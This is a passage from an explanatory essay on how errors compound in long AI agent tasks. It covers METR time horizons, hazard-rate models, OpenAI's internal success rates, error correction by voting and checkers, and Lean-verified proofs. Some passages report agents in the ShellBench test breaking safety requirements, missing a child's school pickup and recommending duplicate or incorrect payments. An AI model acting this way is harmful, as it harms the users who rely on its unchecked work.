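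Brooks himself supplies the best counterexample to slow deployment, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calculates that the total grew by 38% a year, which he calls phenomenal and says he did not foresee. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches, so it did not have to wait for other organizations to change their habits. Waymo is in a similar position, because it owns its cars and sells rides directly to passengers in most of its cities. Brooks's twenty-year timescale fits a factory owner who has to rewire a production line much better than it fits a company that can deploy the technology by itself.

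## Do errors compound when AI agents work on long tasks?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in lectures in 2023 that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. LeCun supposed that each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model never gets back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with this probability:

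P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

This is the product rule for a series system, with tokens as the parts. If the error rate per token, e, is one in 1,000, an essay of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time and a report of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without redesigning the models.

The argument matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a job by themselves, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An agent may write 100,000 tokens on a long job. For it to succeed half the time under LeCun's formula, e would have to be below about seven in a million. Agents make mistakes much more often than that and still finish many long jobs, because they run their code, see that it fails and correct it, and only the uncorrected errors count. Researchers can't calculate the rate of uncorrected errors from how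 often a model gets a single word wrong, so they have to measure how success falls as tasks get longer.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best data on this come from METR, a research non-profit that describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on each task and uses the average of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts the same task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

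A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a long one, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The individual figures are rough. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

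The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

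### A constant chance of failing per minute

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed the simplest explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which is that they have a constant hazard rate. However far an agent has got, it has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls with task length the way a radioactive isotope decays over time, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life.

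Under constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This explains why an agent can have a horizon of only one day even when two days' work is just a day's work done twice.

The model also converts one horizon into another. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is:

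Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its original study, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of a quarter, which Ord judged close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

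A constant hazard would be indirect evidence for something like LeCun's picture on a coarser scale, in which tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord saw one sign that people are different. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have given them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their own mistakes, although pooling strong and weak testers would produce the same pattern, because the weak ones drop out early.

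### Does the hazard fall as the task goes on?

Ord changed his mind within a year. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, the next simplest in the statistics of survival:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and λ sets the overall scale. The shape parameter, k, determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) as the task goes on.

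Ord was persuaded because k came out significantly below 1 for every model Hamilton tested. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved, so nearly all the progress was in λ. For people, k was about 0.37. Each time the agent gets twice as far into the task, the hazard drops by about a quarter at k = 0.6 and by about a third at k = 0.37.

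The table gives the success rate that each value of k implies for three workers who all have the same 50% horizon.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| One-tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

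Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard makes an agent more likely to finish tasks longer than its horizon but less likely to finish shorter ones. An agent with k = 0.6 has a real chance at tasks ten times its horizon, which would be close to impossible under the product rule. But it also fails on 4% of tasks a hundred times shorter than its horizon, about six times as many as under constant hazard. This matters to anyone who needs several nines of reliability, because they have to work at the top of the table, with tasks far shorter than the horizon.

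### Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% and 99%

METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 289 minutes. The other rows are calculated from the two models.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | none |

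METR's estimate at 80% is well below both predictions, though closer to the one with a falling hazard. Ord had expected the gap between the two horizons to produce an unusually low k for Opus 4.5, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Noise may fully explain this. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 289-minute figure, and the METR researcher who wrote the note could not say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

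The discrepancy also seems to have shrunk. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon would be 48 minutes. A METR researcher later quoted an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably the same model.

Estimates of the 80% horizon depend heavily on the statistical method. The METR researcher gave that figure in the comments under *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. The reanalysis put the same AI model's 80% horizon at about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. The researcher replied that METR's method comes closer to measuring the horizon for a random task, and didn't see why the reanalysis got such a low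 number. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

The two hazard models' estimates of the 99% horizon differ seventeenfold, and no one has measured which is right. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its entire suite. The 3/n rule gives the same figure of 300 for a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

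METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits its data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but thinks the main lesson is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The 15 seconds in the table is an uncertain extrapolation, and no one has shown that Opus 4.5 fails one in a hundred tasks that take a person 15 seconds.

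### Tasks that always succeed and tasks that never do

The hazard could appear to fall because some tasks are easier than others, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Ord had raised this explanation in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, but its half-life is 16 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 96% of the time on the easy kind and 25% on the hard kind, or 60% overall. If that 60% came from a single constant hazard, the agent would succeed on 13% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds on 42% because it still completes 84% of the easy ones. As with the delivery robot, the hazard appears to fall because the attempts that last are mostly on easy tasks.

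METR's data largely fit this pattern. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate on these tasks was near 50%, but very few of them had close to even odds of success.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 26 models that a run's success depends much more on which task the agent has, and much less on luck during the run, than a chance of failure per minute would suggest. If each run succeeded independently with the probability that a METR-style curve predicts for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have every run succeed or every run fail. The actual share was 83%.

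In practice, rerunning a "50% reliable" agent does little for a task it never solves, but someone who knows which tasks belong to the reliable third can hand those over with much more confidence than the average suggests. How much more is hard to say, because METR makes only six runs per task. An agent that fails a task 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row, so six successes fall far short of showing that it is 99% reliable.

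Agents look less consistent on everyday office tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a November 2026 test in which agents had to handle emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent that succeeds on 65% of attempts would succeed all three times on 27% of tasks if its runs were independent, and on 65% if it always succeeded or failed on the same tasks. The ShellBench result of fewer than half is compatible with much of that range.

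Users might not notice many of the failures in ShellBench. About 10% of attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3%. These errors compound in a way that METR's scoring would not capture, because a wrong payment stays wrong while the agent continues with the rest of its work.

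### What happens on a very long run of identical steps?

Testing whether agents become more or less error-prone during a task requires keeping the difficulty of the steps constant. Sinha and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. At each turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure to keep following simple instructions.

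Accuracy per step got worse as the run went on, so the hazard rose instead of falling. Part of the cause was what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. When they planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards, as if imitating someone careless. Larger models completed far more turns than small ones, even where the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn, but size alone did not eliminate self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it and could also carry out much longer runs.

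When the steps were identical, the older models' errors compounded faster than LeCun's formula predicts, because one error made the next more likely. This also makes the mixture of easy and hard tasks a more plausible explanation of Hamilton's result than agents growing more careful. However, the experiment is artificial, because the model gets no sign that its running total is wrong, whereas a crash would alert it to a fault in a program.

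Sinha and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue, more optimistically, that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If steps fail independently, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, the two models' scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

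### How quickly are failures falling?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original study, which covered models up to March 2025. They also report that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

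Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. To turn this into nines, take a fixed task that is short compared with the horizon. Its failure rate is roughly proportional to (t/λ)^k, so it falls by a factor of 2^k each time the horizon doubles. A tenfold cut takes this long:

months per nine = 3.6 × log2(10) / k

Under constant hazard, cutting failures tenfold takes 12 months. With k = 0.6 it takes 20 months, because a tenfold increase in the horizon cuts failures only fourfold. The failure rate is also higher to begin with. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail on about 2.5% of one-hour tasks under constant hazard and about 9% with k = 0.6. Even so, 20 months is a sixth of the decade that Brooks allows for robots to gain each nine of reliability.

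The calculation assumes that the trend at 50% success carries over to high reliability. METR expects it to, since the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. Ord quotes doubling times of 212 and 213 days from the original study. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR gets both horizons from one two-parameter curve, and it acknowledged in its January note that the estimates are not fully independent. The trend may also fail to carry over if a few tasks of each length need an ability the agent lacks. Its failure rate at that length would then stop falling until it acquired the ability, however much it improved at everything else.

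### Is a 50% success rate a useful measure?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Some commentators said the model had broken METR's chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, which he called "a low bar", and that there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He argued that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address it. Nobody had data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knew whether those curves would keep rising, and he cautioned that rapid early growth, like a baby's, does not continue indefinitely.

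Marcus is right about the missing data, and METR agrees that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. But an agent that often fails can still be useful to someone who can check its results. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, though those agents failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Marcus also suspected that much of the recent progress came from adding code interpreters and verification to the models. If so, these additions still lower the failure rate of the whole system, though mostly in fields such as programming and mathematics where a program can check the work.

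METR's tasks have that advantage too. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR has started to test less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November study asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are failures of judgment, which would happen as readily on short tasks as on long ones.

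### Evidence from inside OpenAI

The writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed case that the benchmark overstates reliability, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend with a broader index of AI ability gives 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

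Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for such experts, the 33-fold gap could shrink to three- or fourfold. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with an extrapolation. The last 80% horizon he quotes from METR's own chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

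The underlying data come from two OpenAI reports. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for agents working on their own.

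| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones, which take about twice as long. The actual rate in October was 35%. In March it was 13%, when a constant hazard would have implied 5%. Success in real research therefore declines with task length more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, as it does in METR's tests. A Weibull curve through the two October figures, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, has a k of a little over 0.4 and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. That is close to Naam's estimate, and it suggests that short 80% horizons are partly to be expected when success declines so gradually.

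The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. It notes that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. Averaging over jobs this different would produce a falling hazard even if no agent ever recovered from an error.

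OpenAI's figures also give a rough pace of improvement outside the benchmark. If fatal errors occur at random, the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks means that the average number of fatal errors per task fell from 1.47 to 0.78, or by 47%, in seven months. On the longer tasks it fell by 49%. At that pace, a tenfold cut would take about two years, slightly longer than the 20 months that METR's trend implies with k = 0.6. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the estimate could be off in either direction. If they now delegate harder work than they did in March, the agents have improved faster than this estimate.

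## When can checking turn unreliable steps into a reliable result?

A long job can succeed even if its steps often go wrong, as long as something corrects the errors before they accumulate. The mathematician von Neumann (1952) worked out the limits of this approach in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He considered how to build a dependable computer from components that each give the wrong output with a fixed probability, ε, assuming that they fail independently.

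His simplest method runs three copies of a machine and feeds their outputs to a component that reports the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting component also errs with probability ε, so the error rate after the vote is:

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the copies are wrong 10% of the time and the voting component 1% of the time, one round of voting cuts the error rate to 3.7% and a second cuts it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it down to just over 1%, where it stays, because the result can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it. If the voting components err at least one time in six, each round raises the error rate toward 50%.

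Each extra step in a calculation also roughly triples the number of components this method needs. Von Neumann estimated that a calculation 160 steps deep would need more components than there are electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann's better method, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of thousands of lines. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on, and as "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra components push the stray lines back towards the majority. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. If its components erred 0.5% of the time, it would need about 14,000 lines per signal to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He thought this impractical with the components of his day.

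Multiplexing works only if the components err less than about 1.07% of the time and their errors stay independent. Von Neumann warned that a component whose output feeds back into itself can preserve a mistake, so he shuffled the lines in each bundle. Gács (1986) adds that stored information also decays, so a machine has to keep refreshing it.

### What a checker adds

Voting repeats every step. A checker, meaning any test, program or person that accepts or rejects the result of a step, makes it possible to repeat only the steps that fail. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability e, and the checker catches a share c of the errors and never rejects good work. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

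- The work is good and the checker accepts it, with probability 1 − e.
- The work is wrong and the checker misses the error, with probability e(1 − c).
- The work is wrong and the checker catches the error, with probability ec, so the worker tries again.

The worker repeats the step until the checker accepts something, which happens on any one attempt with probability 1 − ec. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore:

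accepted error rate = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

The table applies this to a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors the checker catches | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1 in 991 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 in 9,901 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 99,001 | 99% |

A checker that catches 99% of errors adds two nines to the reliability of each step, even if the worker doesn't improve. If the worker gets 1% of steps wrong, redoing the rejected steps raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to only about 1,010. Most of the extra work is checking, so the method is worthwhile when checking a step takes much less work than doing it.

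### False rejections and shared mistakes

Real checkers also reject some good work. If a checker rejects a share f of correct results, the odds that an accepted step is wrong become:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

If the checker in the example rejects 10% of good work at random, the task succeeds 89% of the time and takes about 1,120 attempts. If it rejects half of all good work, the task succeeds 82% of the time and takes about 2,020 attempts. Random false rejections therefore mostly waste effort. But a checker that rejects good and bad work equally often does not improve reliability, however strict it is.

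Consistent false rejections do more harm. Suppose that for one step in 1,000, a faulty test rejects every correct answer. A 1,000-step task has a 63% chance of including at least one such step, and the worker will then keep trying until it produces a wrong answer that passes. The same happens if a step is beyond the worker's ability. A limit on retries helps in both cases. If the worker errs on 1% of attempts, a sound checker would reject three attempts in a row about once in a million steps, so three rejections are a good reason to stop and ask a person.

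Mistakes that the worker and the checker share are worse still. Suppose a tenth of the worker's errors come from misreading the instructions in a way the checker shares. The checker catches none of these but still catches 99% of the rest, so the task's chance of success falls from 90% to 33%. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot raises it only to 36%, whereas two checkers with no blind spots in common with the worker or each other would raise it to 99.9%. Shared mistakes are another common-cause failure, and an obvious risk when a language model reviews the work of a copy of itself.

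### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a language model through 1,048,575 steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take just over a million. When leading models of the time tried to write out a whole solution, they usually managed five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed on larger stacks.

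Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for every move. Each call supplied the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same one-step approach on this puzzle and another, explains that discarding the history prevents errors from accumulating in the model's context. The approach therefore avoids the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its earlier ones.

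For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with this probability:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so a run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. With a lead of three votes, the system would choose a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the whole run would have about a 0.1% chance of containing an error. A lead of three votes was enough, where von Neumann needed thousands of lines, partly because ordinary software counted the votes and almost never miscounts. Von Neumann's voting components were as unreliable as the rest of his machine.

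Three votes per move meant at least 3.1 million answers. The vast majority of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, although one move took 18 rounds. At the same error rate, a task a thousand times as long would require the winning answer to lead by only one more vote. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no errors. Asking for many moves at a time would also have cost far more, because long answers rarely match exactly.

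The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In two runs over the same 10,000 random positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, however, some positions were much harder for it than others, for no obvious reason. The system therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of confusion. About 10% of very long answers were wrong. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

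The experiment is good evidence that an unreliable model can follow a known procedure for a very long time, but much weaker evidence about jobs in which someone first has to find the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. They also knew the correct answer for every position, so they could measure the error rate and choose the number of votes in advance. They call finding a strategy "insight" and following it "execution", and say they tested only execution. In early trials on multiplying long numbers, their agents split up the problem themselves, with promising results.

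Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right one 23% of the time. On a step that the model usually gets wrong in this way, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Why proofs are the best case

A proof checker tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic instead of relying on agreement between workers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program called the kernel does this testing. Freer (2026), in *Lean*, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An AI can guess wildly and fail thousands of times, and each failure uses only some computing time. The kernel catches practically every invalid step, so the length of the proof hardly affects the reliability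 of the result.

In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude used Lean to turn Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer could check. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude did this in 11 days, largely by itself. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in the result. An author who got 99.99% of these right without a checker would have left about 56 mistakes.

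Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to formalize a proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that he compiled Claude's 13.4 million lines and ran a separate checking tool on them, and the proof passed. He had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound. The achievement mattered to him because it showed that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics.

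The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test because there was no human proof to rely on. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof is 17 million lines long, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics on which Lean users build, still certified the proof in only a day.

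### What people still have to confirm

Lean guarantees that a statement follows from the axioms in use, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what people still have to check. They have to confirm that the author added no axioms, since an extra axiom can assume the result, and look for shortcuts, such as a placeholder used in place of a lemma's proof. They also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the result described in its title.

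A mistake in the theorem's statement is the hardest to notice, because Lean still accepts the proof. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. If a translator added a condition that no numbers could meet, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. People can check the statement of a famous theorem carefully because it is short, even when the proof is very long.

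Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public log of the checks by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. The five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Someone also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got a proof file identical in all 61.5 billion bytes.

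The checker itself can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) demonstrated a bug that made the proof checker Lean appear to accept an invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

One protection is to run several kernels. Lean (2026) lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and notes that disagreements between them can expose bugs that one version alone would miss. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is plausible, but Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs give reason for doubt. The Riemann proof had better protection, which didn't depend on different programmers making different mistakes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm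 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

### When more agents did not help

A perfect checker keeps wrong steps out of a result, but it does not ensure that the correct steps produce a useful result. A team of agents can prove thousands of unnecessary lemmas, or prove the same one many times.

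This happened in the Fermat project, where early attempts with many agents failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). Claude succeeded after the team adopted Prove2Me, a platform that splits a large theorem into small tasks and keeps a shared map of how they depend on each other. DAPLab developed the platform, so it has an interest in this account. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the earlier attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate code. The agents had Lean's kernel to check proofs all along, so what they had lacked was coordination.

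Every move in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle had a fixed place in a known sequence, so they did not face this problem. Most large projects are more like the Fermat proof, where part of the work is deciding what the steps should be.

### Errors that nobody can undo

The checker formula assumes that a rejected step does no harm and that the worker can try again. Both assumptions hold for a line in a proof, and for most computer code if an agent works on a copy and people test the changes before using them. They fail once a step affects the outside world. Nobody can unsend a confidential email, though a bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment.

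A few irreversible steps can limit the benefit of checking the others. Suppose ten steps in the 1,000-step task are irreversible and have no checker, while a checker catches 99% of the errors in the other 990. There is a roughly 90% chance that all 990 checked steps succeed, and about the same chance that all ten unchecked steps do, so the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. Even a perfect checker for the 990 steps would raise the task's success rate to only about 90%. A developer would do better to make the ten steps reversible, for instance by holding payments for a day, or to have a person approve them.

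Driving consists largely of steps like these. A car can reject a planned path that would lead to a collision, but it has to check the path before it moves, usually in a fraction of a second. The check also relies on the car's own interpretation of the scene. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software never correctly identified the pedestrian, so a check based on the same interpretation might well have approved the same path. Stopping to wait for help can also be dangerous, for example on a freeway, and the Cruise car that dragged a woman did so while pulling over as a precaution.

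Checking is also difficult in physical care. A robot that drops a frail patient cannot undo the harm by repeating the lift, and practising on a dummy tests only some of what can go wrong with a person who is frightened or in pain. Some mistakes, such as overlooking the early signs of an infection, may not show until days later. Checks before the act help prevent well-defined errors, such as giving a patient someone else's medicine, but they are less useful when the carer has to judge how the patient is feeling.

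Work that requires open-ended judgement may be easy to undo but hard to check. Anyone can delete a bad research proposal, but recognizing one can take as much expertise as writing a good one. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are bad, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Of the proposals the reviewer accepts, 36% are bad. A second reviewer who judges proposals the same way would hardly improve on that. The only conclusive test may be to carry out the research.

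## What does the last mile imply for forecasts of full automation?

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a machine learns to do 95 of them in no time at all. A person still needs five hours for the rest, so the job becomes at most 20 times as fast, however good the machine is at its share. If the machine takes over 99 hours, the limit is 100 times. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run in sequence. When a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by:

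speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |

In the last column, each tenfold cut in the human share raises the limit tenfold, so most of the gain comes as the human share nears zero. A small effect at 90% automation is therefore weak evidence about the effect at 99.9%.

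Unreliable automation also adds to the share of work left to people. If a person spends five hours checking the machine's 95 hours of work, the limit falls from 20 to 10. If checking takes 20 hours, the limit falls to four. A company can sometimes avoid the limit by changing the job. Online shops, for example, have no tills, so they never needed to build a robot cashier.

### When one bad task spoils the rest

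The bottleneck formula covers slow work but not bad work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. The name comes from the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is:

E(y) = k^α × (q1 × q2 × ... × qn) × n × B

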